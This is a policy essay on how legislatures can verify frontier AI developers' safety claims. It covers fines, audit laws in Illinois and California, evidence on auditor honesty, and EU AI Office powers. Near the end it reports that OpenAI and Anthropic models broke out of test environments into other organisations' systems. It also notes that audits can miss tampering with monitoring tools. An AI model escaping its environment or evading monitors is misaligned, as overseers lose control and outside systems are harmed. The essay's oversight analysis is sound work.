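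The real deterrent is bigger partly because a company can commit more than one violation. The Illinois act lists a false statement and a failure to follow the framework separately, so a company that skips a promised test and then denies it could be fined twice. If a company made the same false claim in four documents and a court counted each one, the maximum fine would be $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million in total. A 20 percent chance of paying that would deter gains up to $2 million. But the act does not specify whether repeating a claim is a new violation, or whether a "subsequent" violation has to come after a judgment on the first.

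Investor lawsuits may be a greater threat. US securities law forbids material false statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. If a false safety claim carries a 2 percent chance of a $100 million settlement with investors, the expected cost is $2 million, ten times that of the first fine. A company might also lose customers, staff or government contracts if the lie were discovered.

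Investors, however, have to show that the lie cost them money, and a lie that gets a profitable product to market sooner may make them money until somebody exposes it. They may also care much less about a small chance of catastrophe than the public does, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

Tobacco shows how large such costs can become and how late they can arrive. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the companies did not settle with the states until 1998. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments over the first 25 years at $200 billion to $240 billion. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a dollar due in 40 years is worth about 14 cents today, and an executive who expects to retire in ten years may not consider it at all.

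Fines, lawsuits and lost customers all depend on someone discovering the lie. A legislature that makes exposure more likely therefore raises all three expected costs, while a larger fine raises only one. In pesticide regulation, the California Report's own example of useful fines, the fines support rules that officials can check. California fines people who break its pesticide rules, but regulators there also evaluate the products through toxicity studies and reassess them as the science changes.

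### Why promise anything precise?

A company facing these penalties can protect itself by promising less. Suppose a framework makes ten precise commitments, such as "an outside firm will test every model at least 14 days before release". If each has an independent 5 percent chance of being broken through ordinary error in a given year, the chance that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. A rival that promises only to "conduct appropriate testing" has almost no such risk. The more careful company therefore gives prosecutors more possible grounds for a case. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework.

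Companies have made this kind of choice before. The first federal cigarette warning, in 1966, was a single line stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". According to Bommasani and colleagues, tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and resisted stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. The line was true but conveyed much less than the companies knew.

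Defenders can cite the California Report (Bommasani et al.), which predicts a "race to the top" if everyone can compare safety practices, because companies with weak practices will attract scrutiny and those with good ones will face less risk of lawsuits. This seems plausible for business customers and insurers, who can press a company for details when its disclosures are vague. But the report expects this race when outsiders verify the disclosures as well as read them. Without that verification, a buyer may struggle to tell a vague framework from a good one.

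A company that already has a precise framework can still weaken it, but it must publish and justify any material change, so the retreat would be visible. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, accepts that SB 53 holds developers to their own commitments but argues that this is too little. The group's later paper, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, claims that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments in the past two years.

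The group proposes letting an agency set minimum standards based on the best of what companies already promise. This would keep much of the flexibility that Bailey wants, because the standards would follow industry practice. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, but the final act has no such ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation finds that no law now in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

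Officials can still reduce vagueness under the existing laws. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make as it implements SB 53. A legislature could go further and require every framework to give a test, a date, a responsible person and a pass mark for each danger it covers, while still letting the company choose the pass mark.

### The exception for honest mistakes

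The other common objection is to an exception in the ban on false statements. In Illinois, as in California, the ban does not apply to a statement that the company made "in good faith" and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". A company's lawyers will claim this exception for almost any statement that turns out to be wrong.

The exception covers only statements that were both sincere and reasonable. Suppose a company claims that its model was "below our High threshold" for help with biological weapons. If the company ran a well-regarded test and researchers later found a way to get more out of the model, the claim was false but probably exempt. If managers sincerely believed the result but had ignored written warnings from their own staff that the test was broken, the claim may not count as reasonable. If they knew that the model had failed a second test, the claim is not exempt,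 even if the first test was well regarded.

Without the exception, a company could be fined for any prediction that proved wrong, so its safest course would be to say as little as possible about risk. Honest companies that tested and published more would risk more fines, because they would publish more mistakes than companies that barely tested.

What counts as "reasonable" depends on what experts accept, and experts disagree widely about how to test these models, so a prosecutor may struggle to show that no reasonable developer would have relied on a given test. The exception therefore protects developers most when they make claims about how dangerous a model is, which are also the hardest claims for an overseer to check. It protects them much less when they give a false date or a false list of testers, because a company normally knows when it ran a test and whom it hired.

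The Illinois exception also applies only to the ban on false statements, not to the duty to follow the framework. A company that skipped a promised test has broken the act even if everyone there honestly believed the test had taken place, although the Attorney General might then seek a smaller penalty. This makes a promise to do something specific much more useful to an overseer than a general assurance about safety.

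### What a state can make a company say

The First Amendment may limit a legislature's ability to require more detail, because its protection of free speech also restricts the government's power to compel speech, including by companies. According to Bommasani and colleagues' summary of the precedents, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" rather than "highly subjective", and if the duty is not "unduly burdensome".

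The leading recent case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the federal appeals court for California and other western states decided in September 2024. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made a company express a view on contested subjects. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce the requirements.

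A few weeks earlier, the same court had decided *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which involved a requirement more like AI safety reports. Another California law required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and to give the assessment to the Attorney General on request. The court objected that this forced companies to give opinions about potential harm, even though the assessments were confidential. A state may therefore not be able to avoid the same objection by keeping AI risk assessments out of public view.

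In November 2025 the court temporarily blocked a California law that required companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but let a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions go ahead. The order gave no reasons, so it only weakly suggests that requirements to report figures are more likely to survive a legal challenge than requirements to report judgements.

A frontier developer could use these cases to make a serious argument that a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment is an opinion the state has forced it to give. California could make a serious argument in reply that a company's description of its own product's hazards is ordinary commercial speech, much like a drug maker's label, and that biological weapons are a different matter from political debate. It could add that the developer chooses its own thresholds.

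The ban on false statements is easier to defend in court, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But if a court struck down only the duty to publish assessments, a company could avoid fines by saying nothing.

The facts that a state can most safely demand are often the ones that a lay overseer can check, but the match is imperfect.

| What the company discloses | Factual, or a judgement? | Can a lay overseer check it? |
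|---|---|---|
| Test date, model version and testers' names | Factual | Yes, with a record or witness from outside |
| Date and wording of a change to the framework | Factual | Yes, with the earlier version |
| Computing used in training | Factual, once the law defines what counts | Only with someone else's records |
| Test score and pass mark | Factual, though the choice of test is a judgement | Whether one exceeds the other, but not whether the score is right |
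| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A judgement | No |

A state that required companies to publish only facts would lose their explanations of why they think their models are safe enough to release, which an expert reader would most want to examine. A legislature could instead require the dates, names, versions, scores and pass marks under one duty and the risk assessment under another, so that a court could strike down the risk assessment duty and leave the other in force.

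## The case for independent auditors

Even when the law makes a developer publish test dates, model versions and pass marks, most of the records that could confirm them stay inside the company. Supporters of independent audits want an expert to read those records and tell everyone else whether the company's account matches them. Investors have long relied on a similar arrangement. Few shareholders could check a bank's books themselves, so an accountant examines them and signs an opinion.

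Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot produce justified trust, because companies have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. They propose that independent auditors verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain work if legislatures took the advice.

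Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a developer's public chatbot refuses to help with weapons. The developer's own staff may still use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. The finding may also go out of date within days if the developer gives the chatbot a new tool or relaxes a filter.

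### Four levels of assurance

"Audit" can mean three weeks of testing through a company's ordinary interface or several years of access to almost everything. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes all the access given at the levels below it, and the costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor must see | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor can miss |
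|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on and off; some internal information; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; computing records; release decisions; past incidents; staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff do not follow | Long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
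| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of every model; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; the hardware itself; facilities, at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

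The invented claim from earlier, that a model tested "below our High threshold" for help with biological weapons, shows how the levels differ. At level 1, the auditor runs some tests of their own but largely takes the company's word for what happened in its March test. At level 2, the auditor reads the logs from March, repeats a sample of the tests and checks that customers are getting the version the company tested. If managers had agreed to keep quiet about a second test the model failed, a level 3 auditor with access to their messages would have a good chance of finding out.

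An overseer who suspects a company of lying therefore needs at least level 3. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They accept that audits at these levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought that with large investments level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

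### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

Of the three states, only Illinois requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the Illinois act, a large developer must "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time, about what a level 2 audit might cost.

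The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that has used such experts as contractors could qualify without having any on staff. Auditors do not need a licence or the state's approval.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not expressly prohibit the auditor from selling consulting services to the developer, and it does not require staff to wait before moving between the two.

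The rule on fees does not address an auditor's hope of being rehired. Suppose an audit costs $1 million a year and the auditor expects four more years of work from the client. If a critical report would halve the chance of getting that work, writing it costs the auditor an expected $2 million, even though no payment formally depends on the result. The loss would affect a small firm most. Brundage and colleagues report that the warning level in other fields is usually 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees coming from one client. For a firm that earns $5 million a year, a $1 million audit is 20 percent.

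The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. That clearly covers documents, but the act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model, so an auditor who wanted either might have to argue for it. The developer can also make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Auditors in other industries work on site when secrets are involved, but an auditor who cannot take notes may struggle to show later how they reached a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record enough for someone else to repeat the work.

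The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with an explanation and advice on how to improve;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out their duties;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
- their conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
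- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The description of methods may be the most useful item for a lay reader. An aide could see from it whether the auditor read test logs and interviewed staff or relied on the company's statements, and could place the audit roughly on the four-level scale. The act does not require the auditor to name a level.

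The signature puts a named person's reputation at stake. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign. But the Illinois act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, so the state would have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. The auditor has no deadline for finishing the report, so an audit of one year could appear well into the next.

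### Compliance, and a redacted copy

The auditor checks whether the company met "the requirements of this Section", the part of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. A company with a vague framework can therefore pass easily, while a rival that made precise promises may get a worse report for missing one deadline. A legislator who compared the two reports without reading the frameworks might well conclude that the company with the vague framework was safer.

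Still, a compliance audit can settle a lot. In the invented example, the auditor can look up the test date, the model version, the testers' names and the threshold in the company's records, which an aide outside the company cannot do. The audit does not establish whether the result means that the model is safe.

The ban on false statements makes the boundary less clear. It is in the same section of the act, so the auditor must also consider whether the company's public claims about catastrophic risk are materially false. An ambitious auditor could take this as a reason to repeat the company's tests, while a cautious one could only compare the claims with the internal results, particularly since the good-faith exception would probably protect a sincere claim based on a respectable test.

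Incident reports come under a different section. The auditor must check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but has no express duty to check that the state received a report of every incident.

The other limit is that the state gets a redacted copy. The company initially decides what to remove, and the auditor does not have to approve the redactions or the summary. Some removals would be proper. For example, it would be dangerous to publish a finding that thieves could easily copy the model's weights, but the Attorney General would want to know about it. As with its other documents, the company must describe and justify what it removes. It must also keep a full copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

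The act also exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General. The drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some of these reports, but the act gives officials no right to request them. A legislature could fix this with one sentence requiring the auditor to send the unredacted report directly to the Attorney General.

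*SB 813* (2026), a July bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes two proposals from June 2026 that go further than Illinois. Anthropic proposed that an outside evaluator publish a review of a developer's risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with the overall level of risk reported. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to hire a licensed organisation twice a year to assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they comply with the law.

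### California starts with the auditors

California's Legislature considered an audit requirement like the one in Illinois but dropped it. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General. The state took a slower route in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws about the auditors themselves, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

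AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from negotiating for a job with a client during the audit. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, had a material role in its subject while employed by the client. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the final law does not.

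The report that AB 1405 requires is better than the Illinois one in one respect, because it must describe the limits of the audit, including any "material gaps" in evidence or access. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. However, the auditor only has to give the report to the client, and no one has to publish it or send it to the state.

SB 813 covers a more ambitious kind of auditor, an independent verification organization, which has shown expertise in assessing a model's risks. The same agency must develop criteria for choosing these organizations by January 1, 2028. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. A developer might still want to, because if someone sues over harm from its model, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

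Each designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the Legislature. Legislators will therefore hear directly from auditors about their standards, methods and funding, but not about what they found at a particular company.

Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813, which he wrote, the first law of its kind in the nation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) instead lists California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. The same article describes another California law, SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. California does not currently require an audit of a developer's plans for preventing a catastrophe.

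The technology industry objected to both bills. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed AB 1405 in a joint letter, which the committee quotes. They wrote that auditors need professional certification, a duty of confidentiality, clear standards and real consequences for misconduct, and that today's AI auditing ecosystem is "virtually non-existent". The Chamber separately criticized SB 813's proposed seven-member standards commission, arguing that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and relies on working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

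Much of the letter is fair. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits, also find that there are no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI audits. The Illinois act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of either exist for AI safety frameworks. But few firms will train AI auditors while hardly anyone has to hire them, so a state that waits for a mature profession could wait a long time. Illinois will start requiring audits a year before California has its registry, and the first Illinois auditors will have to work out many of the standards as they go. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, so at least two prospective clients seem willing to try.

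More mandates may follow. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Do auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them?

The main dispute is about money, and certification and standards would not settle it. An auditor that depends on the company it audits for next year's contract may meet few of Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for believing an expert.

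The best direct test of this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has long required industrial plants to hire private auditors. The auditors measure air and water pollution three times a year and send an annual report to the state's pollution board. Officials had reason to doubt these reports, despite rules meant to keep auditors honest. According to the research centre J-PAL, an audit team could do no more than 15 audits a year, and the authorities could in principle strike off inaccurate auditors.

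Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement over two years. The experiment involved 473 plants. A random 233 of them got the new system, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The abstract published by 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations of development programmes, sets out what changed for the first group:

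- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements, covering 20 percent of the audits.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

The repeat measurements, or backchecks, made it possible to check whether auditors were reporting truthfully. According to J-PAL, the second team visited soon after the auditors and used the same technology and procedures. Both teams measured six water pollutants and three air pollutants. If an auditor reported a legal level of dust and the second team found an illegal one, the plant's emissions might have changed between the visits. But such changes should raise some readings and lower others, so they could not explain why the auditors' readings were consistently lower.

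Duflo and colleagues found the old system "largely corrupted". Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. In 2015 the board changed its rules to require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

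The corrupt audits would have passed almost any paperwork check. An official would have seen a report from a qualified auditor, on time, with plausible numbers that met the standard. But comparing many reports exposed the auditors, because so many readings were just under the limit. Someone with a spreadsheet could find that pattern without knowing any chemistry.

A state could look for the same pattern in AI test scores if developers had to publish the scores with the thresholds for passing. The pattern would be weaker evidence there, because a developer may honestly keep adding safeguards until a model scores just below the threshold and then stop. There would also be far fewer scores to look at.

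### What companies leave out of their own reports

The Gujarat experiment compares two kinds of auditor, but it doesn't test whether auditors improve on self-assessment. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2013) provides some evidence on that question from a small randomized experiment by the Norwegian environmental regulator. On-site audits found more violations than companies reported when assessing their own compliance.

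This does not prove that the companies lied, since an experienced inspector may recognise a violation that a plant manager would miss. Telle called the reports "evasive" in the 2012 working paper but referred to "under-reporting" in the published article. Whether a company hides violations or misses them, its statement that it found none is weaker evidence for an overseer than an outsider's.

Telle also found that telling companies to expect more frequent audits had no effect on their compliance, but an actual audit substantially raised a company's later compliance. If AI developers respond the same way, the Illinois deadline will have little effect until the audits begin. However, the Norwegian auditors worked for the regulator, and a visit from an official may have more effect than one from a contractor the company hired.

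*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compares two sets of existing records. American plants report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, and the Environmental Protection Agency separately measures chemicals in the air. Plants had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other plants, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that a report is false.

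Their other method needs only the reported numbers. In many sets of measurements that range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that start with the digit *d*:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30 percent of the numbers should start with 1, about 18 percent with 2 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who make up figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly. De Marchi and Hamilton reasoned that if the monitors' readings fit the expected pattern, the plants' reports should fit it too.

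Self-reports are not always bad, and they can improve. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied the digit test to companies' reports of lead pollution around a change in regulation. They found signs that the reports had become more accurate, an improvement they call a puzzle.

The digit test would be nearly useless for AI filings because it needs hundreds of numbers on very different scales, and a handful of developers publish only a few dozen scores, mostly percentages between 0 and 100. Comparison with outside records is more promising. A cloud provider's bills or an outside tester's dated report could provide a check on a developer's claims, as the air monitors did for the plants' claims.

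### Which safeguards the states have adopted

The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. The American laws include almost none of these changes.

| Safeguard | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company picks the auditor | Yes, at random | No | No | No |
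| Someone other than the company pays | Yes, a central pool | No | No | No |
| The fee does not depend on a favourable result | Yes | Yes | No specific rule, but a general duty of independence | Yes |
| Someone rechecks the audits | Yes, a random 20 percent | No | Only an investigation after a complaint | No routine rechecks |
| Accurate auditors earn more | Yes, in the second year | No | No | No |
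| Penalty for a bad auditor | Possible loss of certification | None in the act | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General | Possible loss of designation |
| Who receives the report | The pollution board | The company; then the state and the public, with redactions | The company | No rule |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not appear in the table because they do not require audits. The safeguards that Illinois and California did adopt, such as competence requirements, disclosure of conflicts and possible removal, resemble the ones Gujarat had when its auditors were misreporting pollution.

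Illinois could add a central pool fairly easily, because its act already makes every large developer pay the agency a share of the cost of running the law. If there were five such developers and each audit cost $1 million, the agency would need to collect another $5 million a year from them, which they are due to spend on auditors anyway. It could then assign the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues also want to move away from payment by the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026. For level 3, they require the money to come from another source.

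### How far the evidence applies to AI

AI auditors may face more pressure to please their clients than the auditors in Gujarat did. A frontier developer is a far larger client than a single factory, there are few others to replace it, and a bad report could delay a product worth billions. But a leading AI auditor will work in public view, and one well-known failure could put it out of business. The Gujarat auditors reported on hundreds of obscure plants and had less of a reputation to lose.

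Random assignment would be harder for AI. With hundreds of plants, the board could draw auditors from a large pool. An AI regulator might find only three firms able to do the work, of which one has consulted for the developer and another employs people who own its shares. That would leave one firm and nothing to randomize. A state could still keep the company from choosing its own auditor, which may matter more than random assignment.

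Backchecks, however, get easier when there are few companies. A Gujarati auditor with 15 audits a year and a 20 percent chance of a backcheck on each would have a 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96 percent, chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an AI auditor with a single client would have only a 20 percent chance. But a state with five audits a year can backcheck all of them, at least in part, for example by sending a second team to review the same test logs for two days.

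Measurement is the hardest part of the Gujarat audits to transfer to AI. Two competent teams can disagree about whether a model helps with biological weapons, because they wrote different questions or were better or worse at drawing out what it can do, whereas two teams measuring the dust from a chimney with the same instrument should get similar readings. If a backcheck contradicted an auditor's result on such a model, the reason might be an honest disagreement about method rather than dishonesty. Backchecks would work much better on facts in the company's records, such as whether a test took place before release and on which version. The Gujarat evidence therefore supports using centrally paid and rechecked auditors to check compliance, but gives less reason to trust anybody's verdict on safety.

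### What the first Illinois audits would have to show

The first reports could appear during 2028. Readers should first check what evidence the auditor saw. A finding that "the company conducted its tests as described" is useful if the auditor matched ten dated logs to ten entries in the system cards, but nearly worthless if the auditor only heard it from a manager in a meeting. The act requires a description of the information reviewed, so an aide can ask what evidence supports a finding if the report doesn't say.

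The findings should also vary. Companies that follow complicated procedures under time pressure will break some of them, so reports that found every developer fully compliant every year would look a lot like the readings in Gujarat. They could also mean that the frameworks contain too few firm commitments to break. An overseer could tell the difference by comparing each report with the framework and counting the commitments that have a date, a number or a named person.

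Later events will provide another check on auditors. If an employee reveals in 2029 that a developer skipped a promised test in 2028, anyone can look up whether that year's auditor noticed. A few such cases would be better evidence of the auditors' quality than their qualifications are, though only if the relevant findings are not redacted. It would also help to track which companies change auditors after a critical report. The reports will include the names of the people who worked on each audit, so a legislator's aide can keep this record without the companies' help.

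Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests they review the role of legal privilege, which lets companies keep some communications with their lawyers confidential. A company that follows this advice may try to route the most damaging material through its lawyers before an auditor sees it. The Illinois act does not specify whether "all materials reasonably necessary" includes privileged ones, so a court may have to decide the first time an auditor asks for them.

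## The case for government testers and inspectors

When a company refuses to give an Illinois auditor a document, the auditor can mention the refusal in the report but can't do much else. A legislature can give a public inspector a legal right to the document and set a fine for withholding it. The inspector also doesn't depend on the company for future business. Some people therefore want a public body with its own experts to examine developers on the legislature's behalf.

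Kolt and colleagues write that such a body needs, among other things, legal authority and technical competence. Few governments have much of both. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, told Soares that Europe already has the legal powers (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). He said the Commission must give its AI Office the political backing, resources and expertise to use them.

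### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It still treats technical talks with a company as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and may use the formal powers when talks are not enough. Those powers become more intrusive at each step, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

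1. The office can require a company to hand over information, such as model reports and technical documentation.
2. If the information is insufficient, the office can examine the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
3. It can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model from the market. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.
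4. The Commission can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission took the first step quickly, announcing on September 1 that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission asked how they secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release.

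American state agencies have nothing like the European Commission's power to examine a model. *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office do so when a company's documents do not settle whether the company complies, or to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The office must first consult a board of the member states.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets examiners ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the examiners do. Otherwise the company could read their questions and prepare its next model for them.

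In the invented example of the biological test, European examiners could ask the model their own questions, with and without its safety filters, and compare the results with the developer's score. They could therefore check the score's accuracy without the company's agreement.

The Commission chooses any outside experts. It considers whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in the past 12 months. The company can object to an expert but has no veto. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer picks its own auditor.

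The European fine is also large enough to affect a release date. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a new model raises revenue by 5 percent, that a lie avoids a delay, and that the company has a 20 percent chance of paying the maximum fine. The expected fine is then 0.6 percent of annual revenue, or about 44 days of the added revenue from the new model. On the same assumptions, the expected first fine in Illinois equaled only 1.8 hours of that added revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. The 44-day figure applies to any company with more than €500 million in annual revenue, because above that level the maximum European fine is proportional to revenue.

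Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

The procedure can be slow. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Steps such as an information request restart that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time in court. But in an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if it has initial evidence that the company broke the Act.

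### The first two cases

The AI Office first used these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, because their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems during the summer. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Euronews reporting that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

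On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore openly taken only the first of its four steps and had not announced that either company broke the law.

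Even so, European officials could require more when they found the voluntary documents inadequate. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar power.

### Does the research exemption cover a model that escapes?

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The drafters wanted to protect research, according to the explanatory passage on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

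The break-ins happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to argue that a company puts a model into service when the model escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports these comments and a reply from an unnamed Commission official, who said "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

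The Commission took a broader position with Soares, saying that developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the first large training run. The two positions are hard to reconcile. If the duties begin with training, a company breaks the law by running a dangerously careless test, even if nothing escapes. An office that acts only after an escape can punish the company but is much less likely to prevent the harm.

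A company can also use a model for months without selling it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from the testing organisation Apollo Research, concludes that the Act arguably covers this internal use unless the company developed the model and put it into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Testing before any internal use arguably falls outside the Act. On this reading, the Act would cover a model that helps the company's legal department, even if no customer ever used it. A model that only helps researchers build its successor would be a harder case, although that is one of the uses that worries safety researchers most.

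The argument over the summer's break-ins may partly depend on whether the companies had put the models on the EU market before the tests. Critics of the investigation say they had not, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If a company was testing a model that Europeans could already buy, the exemption for testing before release would be a much weaker defence. An official with no technical training can compare the test date with the release date.

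The American state acts avoid part of this problem because they expressly cover internal use, though only through the company's own summaries.

### Access by permission

Other governments have testers, but those testers depend on companies for access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, often before their release. It has no legal right to access these models. Companies grant access by agreement, so they can influence which models the institute tests, when and for how long.

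Unlike a private auditor, the institute does not rely on developers for its budget, but it does rely on them for access to their next model, so it may hesitate to publish a harsh finding. Companies have reasons to cooperate, including free testing by experts and the goodwill of a government. The arrangement has given British officials years of practice at testing models.

Getting access to a model could be slow before August. The Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI, by contrast, offered access to a new model. A test delayed by several months may no longer be useful, because the company may have released a stronger model by then.

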